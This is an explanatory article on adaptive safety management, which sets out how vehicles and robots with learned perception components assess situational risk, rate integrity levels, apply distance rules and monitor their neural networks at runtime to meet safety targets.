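# Adaptive safety management: using unsafe AI components while still meeting a safety target

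## Why would a safety-critical system use an AI component that nobody can show to be safe?

Adaptive safety management is an approach to safety engineering in which a machine assesses how risky its situation is and how well its own parts are working as it operates, and adjusts its behaviour to keep the risk of harm below a fixed limit. Engineers have developed it for cars, robots, aircraft and farm machines that contain a machine-learning component, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can yet show that such a component is safe to the standard these industries demand, so engineers who take this approach treat it as untrusted and try to make the system around it safe instead.

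Safety-critical systems use such components because some tasks have no other good solution. A programmer can write rules for how a brake should respond to the pedal, but nobody has written rules that pick a pedestrian out of a camera image nearly as well as a trained neural network does. In slides from 2022, Schneider, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, said that neural networks outperform conventional software on some tasks and people on some. In factories, AI is attractive for its flexibility. According to *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a project summary from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and cannot compensate when the quality of the material varies, which leads to faulty products and downtime.

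### Safety, risk and hazard

Safety engineers use "safe" in a weaker sense than everyday speech, where a safe machine is one that hurts nobody. *Why Safety Matters*, an article for managers by Fraunhofer IKS director Mario Trapp, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safe machine may therefore injure someone one day, if such injuries are rare enough for their severity.

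*Achieving Trustworthiness Through Risk Management System Theory and Resilience* (2022) defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a sidewalk delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot may still hit no one if the pavement is empty. Engineers focus on preventing the hazard, not the accident directly, because they have some control over the robot but none over who steps in front of it.

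A safety target is the highest rate or probability of harm that a system is allowed to have. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses targets of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft, or one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and about 10⁻⁷ per hour for cars.

People disagree about how to set the safety target. *Safety* suggests that a delivery robot might count as safe enough if its accidents are demonstrably rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause. Trapp's stricter principle is that a new technology must not increase risk for any traffic participant, so self-driving cars that halved total road deaths but killed more cyclists than die today would fail. He doubts that society would accept any trade of deaths against lives saved, and thinks that if it did, the lives saved would have to outnumber the deaths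 by several orders of magnitude.

### How cars get an integrity level

A safety target for the whole vehicle doesn't specify how carefully to build each function inside it, so engineers use integrity levels to grade how rigorously a safety function must be built. General industry calls these safety integrity levels (SILs). The car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, uses ASILs, which run from A, the least demanding, to D. According to EE World, steering belongs in D.

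The procedure starts by pairing a hazard with a situation. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, uses headlights that fail while the car is on a dark, winding country road. The pair is a "hazardous event", and engineers score each one on three parameters:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure, from E1 to E4 for practical purposes, which rates how often the vehicle is in that situation.
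- Controllability, which rates whether the people involved can still avert the harm. The online guide *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* gives the usual thresholds: C1 if more than 99% of drivers could avoid the accident, C2 if more than 90% could, C3 if more than 10% could not.

A table in the standard turns the three scores into a level. For classes S1 to S3, E1 to E4 and C1 to C3, the table gives the same result as adding the digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

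Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, a set of lecture slides, works through an adaptive cruise control that accelerates by itself:

| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | ASIL C |
| Highway | E4 | C1 | S3 | ASIL B |

The possible injuries are worse on the highway, but nearly every driver there could brake in time, while at the crossing there is hardly time to react. The developer then writes a single safety goal, that the car must avoid unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for more than one second, and gives it the higher of the two levels, C, which applies everywhere, including on the highway.

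Controllability is awkward to rate for a vehicle with nobody on board, because no driver can correct its mistakes. Only the pedestrian might still avoid a collision, by jumping aside, so a cautious engineer will usually have to choose C3.

### Why a learned component resists proof

An integrity level in ISO 26262 sets requirements for both hardware and software. For random hardware faults, the standard sets a limit, which at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, it requires developers to write down what the software must do, derive the code from that, then review and test the code against each requirement. It sets no failure rate for software because programming errors do not occur at random, as failures of worn contacts do.

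A learned pedestrian detector has no such requirement to check against. "Detect every pedestrian" cannot serve as one, because nobody can define the set of images that contain a pedestrian except by collecting and labelling examples. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a learned system has only samples in place of a conventional safety-critical system's specification of safe behaviour. Reading the code does not help either, because a neural network's code is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training. This is why Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, call assessment methods that rely on design documents or code ill-suited to components that learn from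 data.

The samples also leave open what the detector will do with an image unlike any of them. A sign-recognition model may handle a stop sign well and then fail when fog sets in, when the sign stands at a slight angle or when the camera ages. Researchers have tried to capture part of this problem in a property that a computer can check, called robustness. For a model *f*, a measure of distance *d* between inputs and a small bound ε, *Safety* gives it as

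∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

In words, all inputs very close to each other get the same answer. No useful model satisfies this for every input. A model that distinguishes pedestrians from lamp posts has a boundary between the two, and inputs close to the boundary have neighbours on the other side. Engineers can check the property for one input at a time, but a check often takes as much computing as several thousand runs of the model. A positive result shows that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a detector is robust on an image if it misses a person in a dark coat both there and in every slightly altered version.

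Bloomfield and Rushby recall how wrong answers led an Uber test car to kill a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software detected an object more than five seconds before the impact, but it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its prediction of her path changed with the classification. No part had broken in the ordinary sense. That matters because ISO 26262, as quoted by Fraunhofer IKS (2022), concerns hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", and a detector that misjudges an unusual scene is behaving as its training made it behave.

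Showing by testing alone that a component meets its safety target would take a very long time. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%, which means T ≈ 3/λ. For the car target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 30 million hours, or 1.2 billion kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. For the aircraft target, it is 3 billion hours. Trapp reports that people ask him how safety can be an issue when companies' vehicles have already driven millions of miles, but a few million miles is far less than the car target requires. The test conditions must also resemble those of later use, and after each retraining the developer has a new component and needs an argument for why the old hours should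 still count.

An error rate that machine-learning researchers consider excellent is still far too high to meet these figures. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and the vehicle meets ten pedestrians an hour. It will miss someone about once in 100 hours, a rate of 10⁻² per hour, which is five orders of magnitude above the target for cars. Trapp estimates the shortfall at "five-to-eight orders of magnitude" but gives no calculation. Comparing the miss rate with the target is rough, because most misses do no harm. The person is well clear of the road, or the detector finds them in the next image a fraction of a second later. But the errors are not independent, because whatever made a person hard to see in one image is usually still there in the next. Even if only one miss in a thousand led to an injury, the injury rate in this example would be a hundred times the target.

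### The cost of designing for the worst case

When developers cannot trust a component, the traditional approach is to assume the worst about it and everything around it. The cruise-control example does this to a small degree, since the pedestrian crossing determines how carefully the developer must build a function that also runs on highways. For machines that work in open surroundings, the worst-case assumptions become very extensive.

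Braking shows how large the effect of such assumptions can be. A vehicle at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. In *Resilience Revisited*, Trapp contrasts a braking distance of 24.1 m with one of 9.6 m, and criticises safety monitors that assume a comfortable deceleration where they should assume a physically possible one. His two figures fit a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² and at 10 m/s². A deceleration of 10 m/s² is about the most that good tyres can achieve on dry asphalt, so a designer can't rely on it in the rain. On snow, with perhaps 2 m/s², the same car needs 48 m. A designer who has to choose one value for all weather must choose the one for snow, and on a dry road the car will then keep five times the distance it physically needs.

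A strict safety rule can stop a machine from working at all. Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), also by Trapp, describes a people mover, a small driverless shuttle, that has to stop whenever a pedestrian comes too close. The rule is sensible on an open road, but in a crowd someone is always too close, so the shuttle stops and never starts again. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* describes the extreme case, in which a monitor that warns about every input makes any neural network safe but reduces its performance.

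*Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (Weiss and Trapp, 2019) concludes that strict worst-case assumptions make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dealing with uncertainties* says they lead to designs that are complicated, costly or ineffective. Both claims come from people who develop the alternative, and neither is supported by cost figures. The braking distances and the stranded shuttle are better evidence because anyone can check the reasoning.

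### The proposal: the present case instead of the worst case

The alternative is a system that carries models of its own safety and evaluates them while it runs. Engineers were working on this well before 2018. *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* cites a 2014 survey by Trapp and Daniel Schneider for the practice of moving safety models into the running system. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiss and Schneider, 2018) then set out a conceptual framework for such a system. The system monitors its surroundings and its own condition, uses the safety models to turn that information into what the paper calls safety-awareness, and then reconfigures itself to perform as well as it safely can. The paper applies the framework to a single car. A year later Weiss and Trapp described the aim as considering ["the actual case instead of the worst case"]. They called the idea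 dynamic safety management, while others, including Fraunhofer IESE, call it dynamic risk management.

The proposal builds on an old idea, that a safe system can contain unsafe parts. *Safety* borrows an illustration from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high makes the installation safe even with thin walls. Training a pedestrian detector better is like thickening the walls, and Trapp wants the equivalent of a valve. He calls safe machine learning technically infeasible today and says that engineers can only assure the system "despite the use of unsafe machine learning". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who are outside the Fraunhofer group, reach the same position in *AI Assurance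 Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and would treat learned components as black boxes that something else must check during operation.

Basing safety rules on current conditions instead of the worst case is newer and easier to dispute. A fixed worst-case rule works without information about the weather, but a car that shortens its following distance on dry roads depends on knowing that the road is dry. If its wetness sensor fails, the shorter distance becomes a hazard. Assessing the situation therefore becomes a safety function, and somebody has to show that it is good enough. The approach depends on whether this is easier than showing that the detector is good enough. It plausibly is for road wetness or the vehicle's own speed, but this is much less clear for judging whether the detector is currently overlooking somebody.

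According to Trapp's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4*, engineers still decide how much danger is acceptable. In all the approaches he knows of, "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". Engineers work out in advance which limit suits which circumstances, and the machine only determines which circumstances it is in. Trapp thinks it should stay that way.

A project that Fraunhofer IKS carried out for Hitachi provides some evidence that the scheme can work. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace, then surrounded the trained controller with protective checks. This architecture builds on a paper by Weiß, Schleiß and colleagues (2018) on undependable software in safety-critical systems. Fraunhofer IKS reports that, in 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check raised the share of runs that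 ended safely, and all of them together raised it more than any one alone. The arm also completed its task less often, because the checks sometimes intervened when the controller would have been safe without them. Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable, but its summary gives none of the rates, so readers cannot tell how close the arm came to any safety target.

### A delivery vehicle as an example

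A small driverless vehicle that delivers parcels in a town might use a learned detector to find pedestrians. Its safety target is one serious injury in ten million hours of driving, and the detector alone falls far short of that. If the vehicle were designed for the worst case, it would drive at walking pace on every street. Under dynamic risk management, it does four things many times a second.

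The vehicle assesses how risky its current situation is. On a wide, empty road at six in the morning, the detector is unlikely to overlook a pedestrian because there are few pedestrians. Outside a school at noon, the same error could kill a child. The vehicle distinguishes these situations using its map, the time, its speed, the state of the road and risk models that engineers prepared beforehand.

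The detector performs well in daylight but worse when a low sun shines straight into the camera. A monitor assesses the detector by tracking it or its inputs and estimating whether the current images resemble those on which it has proved reliable.

The vehicle uses these assessments to set limits on its driving. It may drive at 30 km/h when the road is empty and the images are clear. When it turns towards the school with the sun in its camera, the permitted speed falls to 8 km/h and it must keep further from the kerb. The detector stays in use, but a mistake now does less damage and leaves more time for something else to correct it.

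If the vehicle still breaks a limit, or the monitor rejects the detector's output altogether, a trusted controller takes control. This is a simple program that developers have checked thoroughly, and it doesn't need to recognize pedestrians. It may simply brake whenever a distance sensor reports anything in the vehicle's path. This fallback of braking to a halt reduces availability, the share of time in which the vehicle does its job, because it delivers no parcels until the sun has moved or a human operator takes over.

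## How can a machine assess the risk of the situation it is in?

The delivery vehicle first has to assess how dangerous its surroundings currently are. Engineers already score hazardous events for severity, exposure and controllability during development, so one approach is to store their results in the vehicle and have it look up the ones that apply.

Trapp illustrates this with the cruise control that accelerates by itself. With reliable information about its location, the car can apply ASIL C in the city and ASIL B on the highway, instead of ASIL C everywhere.

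The lower level is useful when something breaks. The car can't change how carefully a component was built, but it can change which components it relies on. Suppose a sensor fails and its substitute meets only level B. If level C applies everywhere, the cruise control must switch off. If the required level depends on the car's current situation, the cruise control can keep running on the highway, where level B is enough, and switch off at the exit.

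The car can also adjust the safety goal. In *Adaptive Safety Control* (Fraunhofer, 2023), Trapp considers a rule that the car must not accelerate by more than *x* m/s² for more than *y* seconds. Engineers write formulas that the car uses to calculate *x* and *y* from the current conditions. The car can also ignore a safety goal wherever the situation that goal addresses cannot occur.

Existing design practice is close to this. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) rates the hazards of automated vehicles in a depot separately for speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and for zones with and without pedestrian restrictions. A vehicle could use its speedometer and a map to determine which of these cases applies.

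### When the situation is uncertain

A city street may turn into a highway gradually, and rain ranges from drizzle to downpour. Trapp's slides therefore assign a value to each of "city", "highway", "rain", "high speed" and "low speed", and combine these values by fuzzy inference, which applies rules whose conditions can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

If a road counts as 0.7 city and 0.3 highway, a simple version of the method weights the city and highway scores by those numbers. Controllability becomes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, and severity becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. With exposure at 4, the sum is 8.7, which rounds to 9, or ASIL C. Speed can lower the result further. One case in Trapp's slides has scores of C2 and S1, which together with E4 make 7, or ASIL A.

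Averaging makes sense for a road that is halfway between a street and a highway, but it is dangerous when the car is definitely on one or the other and the system can't determine which from its position data. With weights of 0.3 for city and 0.7 for highway, the sum of 8.3 rounds to ASIL B, even though there is a 30% chance that the car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. A cautious rule would keep ASIL C until that chance was negligible. Trapp's slides label the values P, the usual letter for a probability, but fuzzy inference treats them as degrees of membership, so a developer would have to decide which they are.

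Salvi, Weiß and colleagues used a fuzzy method to handle gradual changes in the weather. In their simulations of one car following another, the method adapted the driving smoothly as conditions changed. They report that this improved performance without endangering safety.

The sources of information about the situation need their own integrity level. If a wrong map entry can lower a rating from C to B, the map is part of the safety function. In Trapp's slides, the position data and the maps have the same placeholder, "ASIL X", as the component that combines them.

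### Calculating integrity levels on the road

Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*, proposed that a car should continuously calculate its ASIL rating and change its driving to lower it. They first had to replace expert opinion with fixed rules, because experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. For example, if a pedestrian is moving towards the car at 2 to 6 km/h, their rules give severity S1 for car speeds below 11 km/h, S2 from 11 to 16 km/h and S3 above that.

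Khastgir and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard, at 0.8 g, because its radar mistakes water spray for a vehicle. All the traffic is moving at 72 km/h, with one car 40 m ahead and another 20 m, or one second, behind. The rules rate this S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. If the car speeds up to widen the gap behind it, the severity rating falls to S2 and the controllability rating to C2, which gives ASIL B. But the car also gets closer to the one in front, and eventually a frontal collision becomes the hazard. The researchers acknowledge this conflict but leave open how to resolve it.

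The example is a calculation on paper, and it depends on the car detecting the spray. Khastgir and colleagues say the detector itself would have to meet ASIL D. For a car with such a good detector, it might be simpler not to brake for spray, provided another sensor could confirm that the road was clear.

### What exposure means once the situation is known

In the spray example, severity and controllability fell, but exposure stayed at E4. Exposure measures how often a vehicle is in a situation, averaged over its use. A car already standing at a pedestrian crossing is certainly in that situation, however rarely it goes there.

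This can make an assessment during operation stricter than the one made during development. If P(s) is the probability of situation *s* and h(s) is the expected harm per hour in it, the average harm per hour is

Σ P(s) × h(s)

A rare situation contributes little to this sum, so developers may accept a high h(s) there. In the ASIL table, a hazardous event with the worst severity and controllability gets level D at E4 but only A at E1. Once the vehicle is in the rare situation, P(s) is 1, and the same event would get level D. A vehicle that rated risk this way might refuse to drive through conditions that its developers had accepted as rare. Whether long periods of low risk can offset a short period of high risk depends on how risks add up over all situations, which matters for the whole system's failure probability.

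Probability is still useful for what the vehicle cannot observe. The vehicle may detect a row of parked cars but be unable to tell whether a child is standing behind one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that traffic would stop if vehicles assumed a child behind every parked car. They suggest assuming a low probability in the middle of the night, a medium one when children are nearby and a high one when a ball rolls into the street. During operation, the vehicle should therefore estimate the probability of the hidden danger given everything it has observed.

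### Predicting behaviour with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network calculates the probabilities of uncertain facts. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows show which facts influence others, and tables that give the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that influence it. After each observation, a program updates the probabilities of the other facts.

Engineers at Fraunhofer IESE applied this to traffic in *SINADRA* (2020), short for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment. Most earlier methods predict what other road users will do from their positions and speeds, so they detect braking only once a car has begun to slow down. According to Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, the institute's own earlier method had to work in many situations, so it left out the road layout, the light, the weather, the traffic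 rules and how road users react to each other. SINADRA uses these factors as clues to what someone is about to do.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) released the method as open-source software in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*. They demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front brakes. The software first identifies the kind of situation the car is in, such as following another vehicle towards a crossing. A Bayesian network for that kind of situation then estimates how likely each behaviour of the other vehicle is. The software uses these probabilities to generate a range of paths the other vehicle might take, then assesses the risk they pose.

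An example shows how the network handles an uncertain observation. Suppose the driver in front brakes sharply in 60% of cases when a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing and in 2% when nobody is. If the detector reports a pedestrian, and such reports are right 90% of the time, the probability of sharp braking is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 54%. If it reports nobody, there may still be a 1% chance that it missed someone, so the probability is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.6%. When the detector reports a pedestrian, the car can therefore leave more room before the driver in front brakes. The calculation also requires an estimate of the detector's reliability at that moment, which is a separate problem.

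The CARLA demonstration showed how to use the software, but it is weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate in real traffic. A later design gives the network a role in which its errors matter less. In *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the predictions go to a program that plans the car's motion and keeps the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a chosen value. If the car breaks the constraint anyway, a separate emergency braking system takes over. Schneider and colleagues recommend such layering in general. AI-based risk models may form the outer layers, but a conventionally built last layer must be responsible for safety.

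Engineers can also build the network from their existing safety documents. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used a hazard analysis and fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) to find the conditions that affect an object detector in automated parking. A Bayesian network then combines those conditions with the detector's uncertainty.

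### Bow-tie diagrams with changing probabilities

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from the bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers normally use as a drawing. The loss of control they want to prevent is in the middle, the threats that could cause it are on the left, and the accidents that could follow are on the right. The lines between them pass through barriers, which are measures that may stop the chain of events.

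In the diagram for their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in its path. Control is lost when the car approaches one of them too fast. The barrier against this is the learned component that drives the car and should slow down in time. If it fails, a second barrier remains, an automatic emergency brake that uses radar. For a given state *s* of the car and its surroundings, the collision rate is

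R(collision | s) = [R₁(1 − p₁) + R₂(1 − p₂)] × (1 − p₃)

R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which pedestrians and vehicles appear. The learned component handles a pedestrian successfully with probability p₁ and a vehicle with probability p₂, and p₃ is the probability that the emergency brake prevents the collision. All of these can change with the state.

Suppose the car meets one stopped vehicle a minute and no pedestrians. In good weather, the learned component fails to slow down in 10% of cases and the emergency brake fails in 20%, so the rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 collisions per minute. Heavy rain and a dirty camera might raise these failure probabilities to 40% and 50%, which would raise the rate to 0.2. The probability of at least one collision within a minute then rises from 2% to 18%.

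The researchers estimated the real probabilities in CARLA. For the learned component's response to other vehicles, they ran 300 scenes and counted its failures under each condition. Six of the conditions were alarms for blurred or blocked images from the three cameras, and the seventh was the output of a monitor for images unlike the training data. If the component failed *k* times in *n* scenes with a particular alarm setting, they estimated its failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). They then combined the conditions, treating them as independent, and used the same figures for pedestrians because the component recognised pedestrians and vehicles about equally well.

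The researchers tested ReSonAte in 608 further runs with varied weather, camera faults and bright images. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. A forecast that used this average for every run had a log-likelihood of −740.7, while one that used ReSonAte's changing rate reached −709.8. The difference of 30.9 makes the observed collisions about 26 trillion times as probable under the changing rate, or about 5% more probable per run on average. The comparison favoured the fixed forecast, because the researchers calculated its average from the same collisions it was tested on. When ReSonAte estimated more than one collision per minute, it tended to overestimate, which errs towards caution.

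The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but it depends on results from the monitors, and running the monitors lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.7 m in the added time.

The researchers also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet checked these estimates against a large number of runs.

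The car's collision rate was easy to measure because it crashed about 50 times an hour. The target for real cars is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and the method would need far more data to assess a good barrier. If a barrier never failed in 300 scenes, the formula would still put its failure probability at 1/302. With two such barriers and one threat a minute, the estimated rate would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, several thousand times the target. Hartsell and colleagues recognise that accidents are rare in finished products and suggest deliberately searching the simulator for dangerous combinations.

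Multiplying the failure probabilities also assumes that no two barriers fail for the same reason. Rain, for example, can degrade both the camera image and the radar signal. The method accounts for such a common cause only if it is part of the recorded state. If two barriers each fail once in ten cases, multiplying gives one joint failure in a hundred, but a common cause could make it one in ten.

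### Distance rules

A distance rule calculates, without such probabilities, how much room the car needs to avoid a collision if the other road user does the worst thing possible within stated physical limits. The best-known rules belong to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to express a driver's duty of care mathematically. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when two vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The car must then make a prescribed response, such as braking.

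For the lengthwise distance, RSS assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind happens to be accelerating at its maximum rate *a*, continues to do so for a response time ρ, and then brakes at its guaranteed minimum rate. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_min is the braking that the rear car can guarantee and b_max is the hardest braking possible for the front car. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

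Koopman and colleagues calculated the distance for two cars at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration of 0.3 g. If the rear car can guarantee 0.6 g and the front car can reach 1 g, the rear car covers 12.9 m before it brakes and 59.5 m while braking. The front car stops after 31.9 m, so the safe distance is 40.5 m. This is close to a rule of thumb that German drivers learn, which is to keep half the speedometer reading in metres, or 45 m at this speed. With less grip for the rear car, the distance grows quickly:

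| Braking the rear car can guarantee | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

The following distance ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m across all the braking abilities considered. If a developer fixes the assumed braking ability, b_min, at 0.6 g, the car drives far too close on ice. If it is fixed at 0.05 g, the car stays almost 700 m behind the vehicle in front on a dry summer road. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), studies of real traffic show that parameters matching average human driving can be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Trapp compares such fixed rules with the light barriers that stop factory machines, which also cannot adapt to their surroundings.

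Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. A rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are braking, yet still satisfy the formula because its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. They added a condition that the rear car must stay behind the front car at every moment.

Their remedy for the fixed parameters is to divide the operating conditions into small regions called micro-ODDs. One region might cover dry, flat roads and another icy hills. Engineers calculate the worst-case following distance for each region and can prove that it is safe within the region's limits. The proof holds if the car has selected the right region, so all the uncertainty is in that selection. A separate region is useful only if the car can reliably recognise its conditions, which may be difficult. A weather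 report gives the average state of a road, but braking depends on the surface under each tyre. The front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind slides on ice slightly to the side.

Changing regions is itself risky. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car that is keeping a safe distance for dry weather when it starts to rain. The distance is now too short, and increasing it takes time. The researchers therefore set limits on how much braking capacity the car must still have and how long it may take to become safe again. If the car can't meet these limits, it must carry out a fallback manoeuvre. Koopman and colleagues would have the car switch regions early where it can, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

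A car can also estimate grip continuously instead of choosing among regions. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) compares three controllers on roads with different grip. The ordinary controller drove fast but was unsafe on wet and icy roads. A controller with fixed worst-case settings was safe but slow on every road. The third estimated grip as it drove and stayed safe at higher speeds than the worst-case controller.

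### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

*Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a session at the 2021 DATE conference, asked whether it is reasonable for algorithms to determine integrity levels during operation. It pointed out that assessing risk involves a moral decision about how safe is safe enough. A practical objection is that integrity levels sort development work into a few grades, while a vehicle choosing between 25 and 30 km/h needs a finer measure, such as a distance or a collision rate.

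Trapp answers the moral objection by pointing out that the machine only follows rules that engineers have judged acceptable. For the people mover that gets stuck in a crowd, *Adaptive Safety Control* would apply the stopping rule only above 5 km/h. At a standstill, the vehicle would switch to a second set of rules, under which it creeps into gaps while monitoring whether people are paying attention and moving aside. Engineers would write both sets of rules and the condition for switching between them. Trapp makes the same argument about systems that calculate collision probabilities. The probability is a measurement, and people have decided that a vehicle that responds to it as prescribed is safe enough. He warns that safety becomes harder to assure as engineers hand more of this reasoning to the system.

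The reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. Engineers can check every row of a table of braking distances. In ReSonAte, the six camera alarms alone have 64 combinations, even without the weather, so engineers approve a formula and its assumptions rather than each result. For SINADRA, Schneider and colleagues mention a way to build the networks with machine learning, in which case some rules come from data. People remain responsible for such a system, but they have not judged each situation in advance.

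There is also no agreed standard for judging whether a situation is too risky. A target of so many failures per hour does not determine how close the delivery vehicle may pass to a child on the kerb. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, note that manufacturers of highly automated cars have to specify which risks they accept, although nobody has yet concisely defined an "unreasonable" level of risk for these cars. Schneider and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how to combine risk factors into one criterion that separates safe from unsafe situations.

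## How can it tell how far to trust the AI component right now?

The delivery vehicle also needs an estimate of how well its pedestrian detector is currently working. During development, engineers get this estimate by comparing the detector's output with human labels on the same images. On the road nobody labels the images, so the vehicle cannot count the detector's mistakes as they happen.

Most detectors give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 5% chance of error. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The detector also gives no score for a pedestrian it misses.

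Engineers therefore add a monitor. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, a learned model cannot meet a statistical guarantee on its own but might with a monitor. Without a written specification to check against, the monitor has to predict from samples whether the model will handle the current input.

### What a monitor can check

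Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor.

A conditions monitor checks whether the system is within its operating conditions by comparing measurable facts, such as position, speed or visibility, with limits that engineers set during design. The rules are simple enough to verify and certify. Some conditions monitors also predict whether the system is about to leave its operating conditions, because the system or its user needs time to react (*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, 2024). *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes one that learns to make this prediction from a sequence of observations.

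An input monitor compares the current input with the training data. A simple one measures properties such as brightness and flags extreme values. A more elaborate one uses a second neural network, trained to compress and rebuild the training images. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor flags an image when the rebuilt copy differs greatly from the original.

An output monitor looks at what the component does with the input. It may examine values inside the network, compare the answers of several networks trained for the same task, or look for implausible results, such as a pedestrian who disappears for a single frame.

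### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Input monitors look for unusual images, but a detector can label an unusual image correctly and still make mistakes on ordinary ones. Ferreira and colleagues give examples of unusual inputs that differ in how dangerous they are. A network trained without a category for dogs cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images may or may not have trouble with people in winter clothes.

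Errors on ordinary images are common too. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, classified about 91% of the test images correctly. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so an input monitor would have been unlikely to reject the 9% that the network got wrong. People can also cause errors deliberately, for instance by painting black lines on a road so that a car mistakes them for lane markings.

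Many researchers nevertheless score monitors by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images. If the training data contained no snow, a monitor that rejected every snowy image would score well, even if the detector worked perfectly in snow. Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to count how many wrong answers a monitor catches.

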